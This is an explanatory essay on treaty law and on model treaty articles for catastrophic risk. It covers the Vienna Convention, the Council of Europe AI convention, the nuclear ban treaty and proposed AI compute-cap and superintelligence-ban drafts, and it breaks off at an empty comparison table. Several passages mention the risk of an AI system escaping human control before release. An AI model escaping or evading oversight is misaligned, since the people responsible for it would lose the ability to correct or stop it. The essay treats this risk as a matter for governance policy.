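# Model treaty articles for binding international agreements on catastrophic risk

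## What makes a treaty binding, and what a model article is for

A model treaty article is a clause drafted in advance for states to adopt, change or bargain from. Lawyers keep such clauses because most treaties have to settle the same questions (what the parties must do, who checks compliance, how a state joins, how it leaves), and a tested answer saves time. A model article gets legal force only when states put it into a treaty and consent to that treaty.

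### Consent and good faith

Most of the rules on how treaties work are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty. It defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". An agreement that meets this definition is a treaty whether it is called a convention, a protocol or a pact.

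A treaty's binding force rests on consent. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates duties for a state outside it only if that state expressly accepts them in writing. A treaty obtained by unlawful force or the threat of it is void (Article 52). Once a treaty is in force, it binds its parties, and they must carry it out in good faith (Article 26). This rule is called *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". Good faith means that a party may not follow the letter of a clause while defeating its purpose. Nor may a party use its domestic law to justify failing to carry out a treaty (Article 27), so a government whose parliament refuses to pass the necessary statute is still in breach.

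A treaty is binding in that breaching it is a legal wrong, although no world police force enforces treaties. A breach gives the other parties definite rights against the state that committed it, including in some cases the right to stop performing their own obligations.

The Convention's rules can apply even to states that have not joined it. The International Trade Centre's guide *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* classes the Convention as a codification of customary law, meaning rules that states already follow because they regard them as obligatory. This matters for any agreement on AI because the United States signed the Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it. American officials still treat much of it as customary law.

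### A treaty's life, from draft to end

The Vienna Convention itself went through these stages. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that answers to the UN General Assembly, finished seventy-five draft articles in 1966 and recommended a conference to turn them into a convention. Governments then negotiated the text in Vienna in two sessions, in the spring of 1968 and the spring of 1969. A delegate at such a conference normally carries "full powers", a document that proves the right to act for a state, but presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need one.

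Negotiation ends with adoption, which fixes the final text. By default, adoption requires the agreement of all the states that drew up the text or, at a conference, a two-thirds vote. The Vienna conference adopted the Convention on 22 May 1969, but the Convention did not yet bind any state.

Signature opened the day after. States can agree that signature alone will bind them, but for most large treaties it does not. Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty that still needs ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

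Ratification is the international act by which a state consents to be bound, usually by depositing a document with the depositary, the state or organization that keeps the treaty's records. People also use the word for the vote in a senate or parliament that often comes first, but that vote is a domestic step and does not bind the state internationally. A state that did not sign the treaty can join by accession, which has the same effect. When joining, a state may attach a reservation, a statement that it does not accept some clause, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would undercut the treaty's purpose.

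The treaty then enters into force, which means it starts to bind the states that have consented to it. From that point on, those states are called "parties". Negotiators can set the condition for entry into force in the treaty. If they don't, the treaty enters into force once every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound. The Vienna Convention needed the consent of thirty-five states, and it entered into force on 27 January 1980, more than ten years after its adoption. States that want to start sooner can agree to apply a treaty provisionally in the meantime.

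Unless a treaty sets its own rule, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so the old text can remain in force for some parties while the new text applies to others. A treaty ends on its own terms or when all parties agree to end it. If it has no exit clause, a party generally cannot withdraw under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the party must give at least twelve months' notice.

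### A treaty and a pledge

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. *US AI accord*, in Business Standard, describes the accord's four layers: technical controls inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

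The accord is not a treaty, most obviously because its signatories are a president and some companies, and a treaty needs states on both sides. But a document signed only by states may not be a treaty either. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, thirty-five governments made detailed promises on borders and human rights, but the text is not a treaty because they intended to commit themselves politically and not legally.

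The accord's vague wording is a separate weakness. According to Nautilus, Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, complained that the accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or offer a way to measure them. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objected that it sets no consequences for a breach. Many treaties are just as vague, but their parties must still interpret the words in good faith, and they can press legal claims against each other over that interpretation.

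The advantage of a pledge over a treaty is speed. Officials and companies met to set dates on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and said they "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. But the accord provides no remedy if a company misses either date, and any signer can withdraw without notice.

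### Four kinds of model text

People use "model" for texts with very different standing, and a clause can look identical in all of them.

A *standard agreement* is a text that an agency offers to one state after another. The best-known examples come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons and negotiates its inspection agreements from model texts. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, requires non-nuclear states to accept inspections but leaves the details to these agreements. A standard agreement gives dozens of states nearly the same duties without a new conference each time. However, it requires an existing agency and usually a parent treaty that directs states to that agency. A state that has not signed its own copy has no duties under it. These agreements also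 fall outside the 1969 Vienna Convention, which covers only treaties between states. A 1986 United Nations convention deals with agreements that involve international organizations.

*Draft articles by an expert body* carry the authority of the experts who wrote them. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the law of treaties* (1966) included a commentary on each article, and their definition of a treaty passed into the Vienna Convention almost word for word. Expert articles sometimes matter even without a treaty. Courts regularly cite the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which no conference has turned into a convention. But experts cannot bargain on behalf of governments. They cannot offer one government a concession on inspections in return for its vote on the budget, and the hardest clauses in an arms agreement tend to come out of such exchanges. Expert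 drafting is also slow. The Commission chose the law of treaties as a topic in 1949, 17 years before it produced the 1966 articles.

A *chair's first draft* is written during a negotiation. The presiding diplomat listens to the delegations, then tries to combine their positions in a single text for everyone to debate. It is the closest of the four to a real treaty, since it already reflects what governments have told the chair they could accept. But the chair can't turn the draft into a treaty without a mandate to negotiate one. In November 2026, UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on a rule book, but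 the conference did not take up the proposal.

A *private or campaign draft* is written by people who have no part in the negotiations. One example is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a full text of a ban on artificial superintelligence published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, published a fifteen-article agreement with the same aim in November 2025. *A Draft of a Treaty* says that its writers are "not well-versed in international law", calls its numerical limits guesses, and predicts that governments would spread its contents over several treaties. A private draft can set out a complete design years before any government wants one, and it gives critics actual wording to attack rather than a slogan. Its weakness is that no state has given anything up to get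 it, so a clause may read well only because nobody with something to lose has objected to it yet.

A private draft also needs a state to introduce it in a negotiation, and the states now asking for a treaty may want a different one. In September 2026 Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, which is far from a ban. A framework convention sets general duties and leaves specific ones to later protocols. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought it too late to ask for a safety pause and argued for institutions that can set safeguards and standards.

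### Why catastrophic risk strains the rules

A catastrophic risk usually means the chance of an event that would kill so many people that the world could not cope, or that would end civilization or humanity. International law has no settled definition of the term. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar examples, and advanced AI is a newer and more disputed one.

The AI drafts use several technical terms. Developers *train* a modern AI system by having computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. Training runs on *AI chips*, processors built for this kind of arithmetic, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations, or *FLOP*, each a single step of arithmetic. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do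 about 990 trillion of these per second in a common number format, or roughly 8.6 × 10^19 in a day at full speed. Researchers use *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) to mean AI that is better than humans at every kind of thinking; Nautilus reports that most experts do not believe it exists yet. But on the day of the accord, Trump ordered the government to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. Treaty interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a term unless the parties intended a special one, so a ban on "superintelligence" that did not define it would leave room for dispute over whether it covered a chatbot.

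The first problem with applying treaty law to catastrophic risk is the remedy for breach. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a serious breach can entitle the other parties to suspend the treaty or, if they are unanimous, to end it. If a breach by one party radically changes the position of all the rest, as in the standard example of disarmament, any of them may suspend its own performance. This makes sense when each state carries the duty for the others' benefit, as with a tariff cut, but much less sense when the forbidden thing endangers everyone no matter who builds it, because each state that suspends is then free to build it too.

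Treaties also differ in how many breaches they can survive. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and acquired nuclear weapons; North Korea joined, left and did the same. Most observers still count the treaty a success, because without it the number would probably have been higher. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft starts from the claim that even one superintelligence, anywhere, is too many. Suppose ten states could each build the forbidden system, and each has a one per cent chance per year of trying, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tries within twenty years is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. In most fields, a treaty with that level of compliance would be a great success. Under the draft's premise, it would have to catch nearly every attempt before completion, and punishment afterwards would be worth little.

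People dispute this premise. If developers could control such a system, or if the danger grew gradually with the number of systems in use, partial compliance would provide partial safety, as it does with nuclear weapons. Trump has called the fear of extinction a hoax, while Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, thinks humans would probably lose control permanently. A drafter does not have to settle the dispute, but how intrusive a clause can justifiably be depends on which premise the drafter adopts.

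Irreversible harm also prevents governments from improving a treaty in the usual way, by learning from its failures. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered an Iraqi nuclear weapons programme that routine IAEA inspections had missed. Governments had time to respond, and in 1997 the agency's board approved a new model protocol that gave inspectors wider access. If the first hidden superintelligence project left no chance to respond, the drafters would need to include the equivalent of that protocol in the original text.

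## How a draft becomes an adopted treaty

Any government that dislikes a strong clause in a first draft has several chances to weaken it during negotiation. The stages of negotiation are much the same whether the subject is AI, warheads or vaccines.

### The mandate and the zero draft

A negotiation starts with a mandate, a decision by a body of governments about what kind of text to produce, who may take part and, often, how participants will make decisions. Delegates later use the mandate's wording to rule proposals out. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly called a conference to negotiate "a legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons, leading towards their total elimination". Under that wording the conference had to write a ban but could leave the dismantling of warheads for later.

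The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, chose a broader mandate for its AI treaty. In 2019 it set up a committee to study whether a treaty was feasible, according to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and in 2022 another committee took over to negotiate one. The advocacy group CAIDP, in *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, describes the task as a binding instrument "of a transversal character", meaning one that covers every sector rather than policing or medicine alone. The phrase left open whether states would have to hold private companies to the same rules as public bodies, and delegations argued about this until the end of the negotiations.

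The chair then usually circulates a zero draft, so called because no delegation has agreed to anything in it. Its writer still has some power, because delegates mostly edit the text they are given. A clause already in the draft stays until somebody objects, but adding a new one takes a sponsor willing to put time and goodwill into it. Campaigners with a model article therefore try to reach the chair early.

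### Brackets, readings and legal review

Negotiators put square brackets around words they have not agreed on. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has many of them. In one line of the preamble, delegations had not yet chosen between empowering "children" and "girls". A sentence about privacy had three versions, Options A to C, and Option A left open whether to refer to "protections for" privacy or a "right to" it. The difference matters because a person can claim a right in court, whereas a protection may be whatever the government decides to provide. Delegations had also not agreed whether the parties would adopt the procedures for their later meetings "[by consensus]".

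Delegations go through the whole text in passes called readings. The July 2023 draft followed the first reading and used asterisks to mark provisions that the chair had proposed but the committee had not yet discussed. The second reading produced the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in December, with every provision still under a "scrutiny reservation", which a delegation enters when its government has not finished checking the wording. A clause without brackets may therefore still be months from agreement. Most delegations also withhold their final consent until they can see the whole agreement.

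A chair can resolve disputed text in brackets in several ways. The easiest is to find a phrase vague enough for both sides to accept, which is largely why "as appropriate" appears so often in treaties. The chair can also have the treaty let each party choose between the competing options, move the subject to an annex or a later protocol, or drop it.

After negotiations end, lawyers and translators look for broken cross-references, terms that change meaning from one article to the next, and differences between the language versions. They are not supposed to reopen the substance. The negotiating states then adopt the text and authenticate it. Under Article 10 of the Vienna Convention, authentication establishes one text as authentic and definitive. States can choose their own procedure. If they don't, their representatives sign or initial the text, or sign the final act of the conference.

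After authentication, even a translation error needs a formal correction. The official copy of the AI convention from the Council of Europe (2024) carries a note that the ministers' deputies corrected the French text by a decision of 30 April 2025, almost a year after adoption.

### Consensus or a vote

Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, a conference adopts a treaty text by a two-thirds vote unless the same majority chooses another rule, and many conferences prefer consensus. Consensus means that no state formally objects when the chair proposes to adopt the text. Governments often join a consensus and then state for the record which clauses they dislike. Because any delegation can block adoption, the text tends to move towards what the least willing state will accept.

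When negotiations require consensus, one or two states can block a treaty. Talks on a verification protocol for biological weapons worked by consensus and collapsed in 2001. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a consensus conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons. The treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

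A vote allows the majority to keep a clause that a few states strongly oppose. But a state that loses the vote can decline to join the treaty, and then the clause does not bind it.

Consensus also doesn't guarantee that the reluctant states will join. Negotiators of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea worked by consensus for years and made large concessions to the United States. In April 1982 the United States called for a vote and voted against the text, which passed by 130 to 4 with 17 abstentions. Other governments rewrote the rules on seabed mining in 1994 to meet American objections, but the United States still hasn't joined.

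For a treaty on catastrophic risk, the right adoption procedure depends on who is able to cause the catastrophe. If only a handful of states can build the dangerous technology, a strong treaty that they don't join does not reduce the danger. It may be worth weakening the text considerably to bring them in, but not so far that it permits the dangerous activity, because such a treaty would achieve nothing even if every state joined. Supporters of treaties adopted by majority vote add that a ban can put pressure on states outside it, by making a weapon disreputable and by giving those states' own citizens and banks a standard to cite. This pressure takes years to build and works better on governments that care about their reputation.

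### The Council of Europe convention on AI

The AI convention's scope clause began as a strong text and changed in a negotiation that sought to include the United States. Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied the treaty to AI systems throughout their life, "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". It excluded only systems for national defence. Article 8 separately allowed states to restrict certain procedural rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision, on several grounds, including national security. Any restriction had to be "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society".

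By July 2023, the Council of Europe's working draft no longer contained the wording about private actors. Article 4 covered any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, without specifying whose. An asterisk marked the article as the chair's wording, not yet the committee's. The draft now also allowed national security exceptions to a whole chapter of principles, including transparency, accountability and privacy, provided that a state's domestic law and international obligations already permitted them.

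The final bargain appears in the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which went to the organization's Committee of Ministers in March. Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose, and must declare how it will do so. It may apply the convention's principles and obligations to these actors or take "other appropriate measures", and it can amend its declaration at any time.

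The same article does not require a party to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. It drops the zero draft's proportionality test and still excludes defence from the convention entirely.

The bans also became weaker. The zero draft prohibited some practices outright, including certain uses of social scoring to decide who gets essential services. The July 2023 draft required the parties to create mechanisms for a moratorium or ban, but by March 2024 the text required each party only to "assess the need" for one.

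Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 (Council of Europe explanatory report, 2024), with the scope clause in substantially this form. Those that drew it up included the 46 member states, the European Union and 11 non-members, among them the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Press reports during the talks named the United States as the main advocate of a narrower duty on companies. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also traces the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

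The organization's own parliamentary assembly regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Under the clause, two parties to the same treaty can have quite different obligations. A defender of the clause could answer that every party still has some duty regarding companies, and that a declaration makes each party's choice public.

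The declarations already differ. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The European Union will do so through its AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" without listing them. The Dutch government's Treaty Database includes these declarations in its entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In late October 2026, the entry showed 21 signatories: fifteen member states of the Council of Europe, the European Union, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

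Only the European Union has ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It did so on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The convention is not in force, because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The European Union is not a member, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members.

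The concessions probably helped win some of the signatures from outside Europe, but more than two years after the treaty's adoption, they have not led any state to ratify it.

A treaty on catastrophic AI risk could not copy this scope clause, because Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exclusion makes some sense for a treaty about surveillance and discrimination, where harm usually starts with use. But if the concern is that a system could escape control before its release, the clause exempts the most dangerous period.

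### The model nuclear convention and the ban treaty

The nuclear ban came about in the opposite way. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament specialists published a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a complete draft treaty for abolishing nuclear weapons. Costa Rica circulated it at the United Nations and, with Malaysia, submitted a revised version in 2007.

The model prohibited the development, testing, production, stockpiling, transfer, use and threat of use of nuclear weapons. It also set out five phases of disarmament for the nuclear-armed states, starting with taking weapons off alert and ending with putting the nuclear material under international control. A new agency would have carried out inspections. Individuals would have faced criminal liability for violations, and people who reported secret weapons work would have had legal protection.

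Twenty years after the first version, a conference under a Costa Rican president, Elayne Whyte Gómez, wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in about four weeks of sessions. The treaty kept the broad prohibition, including the ban on threats, which was missing from the president's first draft in May 2017 but which negotiators restored during the talks. It reduced the provisions on national criminal law to a duty on each party to prevent and punish forbidden activity on its territory.

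The adopted treaty omits most of the draft's disarmament provisions, including the five-phase schedule and the dedicated agency. Parties without nuclear weapons must keep at least the IAEA inspections they already accept. A nuclear-armed state that joins must immediately take its weapons out of operational status and destroy them under a time-bound plan. A "competent international authority", which the treaty leaves the parties to designate, will verify the destruction.

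This is partly because of the mandate, but more because of who attended. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did almost every country that relies on American nuclear protection. Delegates could hardly settle how to count and dismantle warheads without any of the states that had them, and details they invented might have given states considering joining later more to object to.

The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part. It asked for a vote on 7 July 2017, and the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands voted against, citing among other things weak verification and a conflict with its NATO commitments. The United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they did not intend ever to join.

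The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and has more than seventy parties, none of them nuclear-armed. It therefore contains a clearer prohibition than the consensus text on AI, but it has not led to the removal of any warheads. Its supporters wanted to establish a legal norm that nuclear-armed states could join later, and they never expected quick disarmament. Whether this will work remains uncertain. The model kept a detailed design in circulation for two decades, but its provisions on dismantling and inspection depended on the states that refused to take part in the negotiations.

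### Framework conventions and the postponed annex

If governments agree that a problem exists but not on what each must do, they can write a framework convention. It states general duties, sets up a regular meeting of the parties, and provides a procedure for adopting protocols. Each protocol is a separate treaty, so a state can join the framework and refuse a protocol.

The ozone treaties have produced the best result so far. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) required cooperation and research but set no limits on any chemical. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol limited the main ozone-depleting chemicals. The climate talks went more slowly. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets, in 1997. The protocol took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it, though it had ratified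 the convention.

Unlike climate negotiators, the ozone negotiators had a small number of producers to deal with, substitutes within reach and, soon after 1985, alarming measurements from Antarctica. A framework gives states a place to negotiate limits, but it doesn't make them willing to accept any. An obvious objection to Singapore's proposal for a framework convention on AI is that no limits would apply in the years between framework and protocol, and some people fear that a single AI failure could be final. The reply is that a ban nobody will negotiate would also leave AI without limits, and would build no institution in the meantime.

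The AI convention is itself a framework, though this took time to settle. The title of the revised zero draft (Council of Europe, 2023) still had "[Framework]" in brackets. By July of that year the word appeared without brackets, and the preamble recognized that further instruments might supplement the convention.

Negotiators can also postpone one hard issue by moving it to an annex. An annex is normally part of the treaty, so a party can't accept the main text without it. The World Health Organization (WHO) used this method for its Pandemic Agreement, which it decided to negotiate in December 2021. The hardest issue was a trade between poor and rich countries. Scientists need samples and genetic sequences of new pathogens quickly, and the countries that supply them want a share of the resulting vaccines. Indonesia had stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus in 2007 because foreign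 companies could use them to make vaccines it couldn't afford.

Article 12 of the agreement outlines the exchange. Participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency, donating at least 10 per cent and offering the rest at affordable prices. The agreement left it to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing to set out how manufacturers would join, what contracts they would sign and who could use the genetic data.

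A committee of the World Health Assembly approved the agreement on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. The United States had already left the talks. The assembly told a working group to bring the annex to its May 2026 session. The agreement cannot open for signature until the assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs sixty ratifications to enter into force.

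This condition protects the countries that supply samples, because nobody can take the parts they like and then lose interest in sharing vaccines. But the issue that almost blocked the main text can still hold up all of it, including articles on prevention that hardly anyone disputes. The drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice if they put inspections in an annex. They could let the rest start without the annex and risk never getting inspections, or they could make everything wait for it.

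### Expert drafts and their sponsors

A treaty can take many years to adopt even when respected lawyers have already finished a draft. The International Law Commission completed eighteen draft articles on the protection of persons in disasters in 2016 and recommended a convention. The General Assembly discussed them for eight years before deciding in December 2024 that states should conclude a treaty by the end of 2027.

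Some governments have used the time to rewrite the draft. Japan's tracked changes, in the United Nations' *(Convention) on response to disasters, and reduction of the risk of disasters*, repeatedly replace duties with options or recommendations. The Commission wrote that a state "has the duty to" seek outside help when a disaster manifestly exceeds its capacity, and Japan changed this to "may". Japan also changed "shall" to "should" in the requirement that states reduce the risk of disasters. It deleted perhaps the most important sentence in the draft, which forbids a government to withhold consent to foreign aid arbitrarily. After Cyclone Nargis in 2008, Myanmar's military rulers kept foreign relief workers out for weeks while survivors went without help. Japan also added a paragraph that limits each party's obligations to what its national laws and annual budget allow.

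These are Japan's proposals, and the other delegations may reject them. They do show that a few changes in wording can undo a model article. Japan took the word "duty" out of two headings but kept the order of the articles and most of the definitions, so a reader who skimmed the text might not notice that the main obligations are gone.

A private draft can fail before any delegation edits it. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Crawford, Dugard, Heymann and colleagues, 1998), published by the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on these weapons, would make work on them an international crime. This would fill a real gap, because the existing treaties on these weapons mainly address states, and a suspect could be safe in a country that had no jurisdiction over a crime committed abroad. Under the draft, any party that found a suspect on its territory would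 have to extradite the person or submit the case for prosecution, and holding an official position would be no defence.

The drafters prepared about as well as a private group can. *International Criminalization of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Meselson and Perry Robinson, 1998) describes work that began in January 1996 and included three workshops. The workshop in Cambridge, England, brought together members of the International Law Commission, officials from the British defence ministry and the American justice department, and Rolf Ekéus, who had led the UN weapons inspections in Iraq. The drafters borrowed the duty to extradite or prosecute from treaties already in force on hijacking, hostage-taking and torture. They also kept improving the text, and the December 1998 version made it a crime to build or keep a production facility, which the September version did not.

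The last step of the plan was to find several states to introduce the draft in the General Assembly, which would send it to its legal committee for negotiation. That negotiation never took place. The officials at the workshop had attended in a personal capacity, so their advice did not commit their governments. The draft also exposed serving officials and soldiers to prosecution abroad, which probably made governments less willing to support it. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required all states to outlaw efforts by non-state actors to acquire the weapons covered by the draft, a requirement that applied to terrorists but not to state officials.

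IFIT, a non-governmental organization that works on peace negotiations, did more groundwork with governments before asking them to negotiate a more recent private draft. Its *Draft Articles of The Convention for the Support, Protection and Acceleration* (2026) would set up a system to support mediation in civil wars and similar conflicts. IFIT consulted UN member states, mediators, former combatants and law firms in two rounds between 2021 and 2024 and revised the text in between. It describes the draft of June 2026 as the opening of "a formal diplomatic negotiation phase". Governments could request benefits under the draft and would not have mediation imposed on them, so the case for it is easier to make than the case for a treaty that would imprison their officials or close their laboratories.

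## Draft treaties on advanced AI

Several groups have written or outlined treaties that would ban some of the work AI laboratories do now. None of the groups represented a government. The proposals differ most over when limits would apply. Some would ban large training runs from the first day, one would let a run continue until testers found it too dangerous, and another would leave most limits to later protocols.

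### The drafts of 2023

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which would have set two limits on the size of training runs. Only a joint international laboratory could have trained models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could have trained models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory would also have worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A joint laboratory would remove one reason to race, because no member would have to fear that a rival would build the most powerful systems first. But it would also put those systems under one management, with no competitor if that management went wrong.

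*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) draws on principles from Bilge's text, the NPT and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, a ban backed by inspections. (Scholefield and colleagues list Akash Wasil as a co-author of the paper.) The fourteen-article draft would require each party to ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, civilian or military, and to regulate those above 10^21. It would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, whatever the size of the training run. Governments would rehearse plans for halting a run in an emergency, open a hotline between leaders and protect whistleblowers.

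The ban covered possession and use as well as development, and it had no exception for existing systems. Read literally, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. MIRI's *Summary* puts GPT-4's training compute above 10^25 FLOP.

Verification was the weak part of the draft. Each party would have reported its own large concentrations of AI chips, then negotiated in good faith on inspections and an international agency. The NPT contains a similar promise to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. It has bound the United States, Russia and Britain since 1970, and China and France since 1992, but all five still have nuclear weapons.

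The closing articles, which covered signature, ratification, withdrawal and the official languages, were much closer to complete. The treaty would have needed only two ratifications to enter into force, so two countries with no AI industry could have brought it into effect. The text was recognizable as a treaty, though it needed proofreading (Article XI refers to a "FLIP threshold").

### A conditional pause and a framework convention

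Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which lists provisions but has no drafted clauses. Governments' AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and periodically test models above it during development, with access to their inner workings. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. Otherwise, development could continue, so people would lose fewer of AI's benefits than under a standing ban.

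A pause would depend on safety tests that may not be good enough. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers generally regard such testing as an immature science, and that Britain's institute says it cannot certify a system as safe. The institutes also have a conflict of interest. Each may get the necessary access only to models from its own country, so the American institute would probably decide whether to pause an American company in a race with a Chinese one. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could conduct inspections to reduce suspicion, but each state would still be responsible for enforcing a pause.

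In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas examined a framework convention on AI in 2024, two years before Singapore proposed one. They complained that people who propose new AI institutions tend to neglect treaty design and rely on loose analogies with existing bodies. They also warned that a framework convention could be as ineffective as many earlier ones. They proposed a hybrid treaty with a wide scope but specific obligations from the start on issues where states already agree. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas also advised governments to list the planned protocols in advance, with a timetable for each, and to attract members with market access and a share of AI's benefits.

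A hybrid would give the convention some force before the first protocol. However, governments disagree on whether to halt large training runs, so that question would have to wait for a protocol, and setting a timetable cannot resolve that disagreement.

### The MIRI draft

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at MIRI. It contains fifteen articles, with notes on the reasoning and the older treaties behind them. The paper starts from the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It proposes an agreement led by the United States and China, which other states would join.

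A related text on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website has almost the same wording in places but spreads power more widely. Under its *Article III*, the council can settle some changes by majority vote if it fails to reach consensus within 24 hours, and all parties pay for the agency on a scale derived from the UN's. In the MIRI draft, each council member has a veto and only council members pay.

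Article I forbids the parties to develop superintelligence or to let anyone in their jurisdiction do so, and Article II defines the terms. Article III sets up an Executive Council and a technical body to run the agreement. Article IV limits training runs, and Article V requires all but small clusters of AI chips to be moved into monitored facilities. Article VI puts chip production under supervision, and Article VII lets inspectors check how the chips are being used. Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier, and Article IX obliges each party to enforce those restrictions domestically. Article X covers intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Article XI allows disputes to go to the council, and Article XII permits action against a violator, including force as a last resort. Article XIII lets the technical body test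 new models, Article XIV governs amendments, and Article XV allows withdrawal on a year's notice.

Much of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes from arms control agreements. The preamble and Article I follow the NPT. The short-notice inspections and the dispute procedure come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The rules on declaring and concentrating equipment come from START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below the level developers have already reached. They concede that a precedent shows only that governments can set up such a mechanism, not that it would work for AI.

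Some of the borrowing is loose. Scher and colleagues say their council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the IAEA. It has 35 members and can decide by vote, whereas the council starts with two members, either of whom can block a decision. Villalobos and Maas had complained about this kind of analogy a year earlier.

The text is also unfinished. Scher and colleagues leave many details, including a precise definition of an AI chip, to unwritten annexes. No article covers signature, ratification or entry into force, although Article V gives the parties 120 days from entry into force to register their chips. A lawyer could quickly supply standard wording, but governments would still have to decide which states, and how many, must ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

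The table compares the two full drafts with the two outlines.

| | Compute-cap treaty (2023) | Framework convention (2024) | Conditional treaty (2025) | MIRI draft (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
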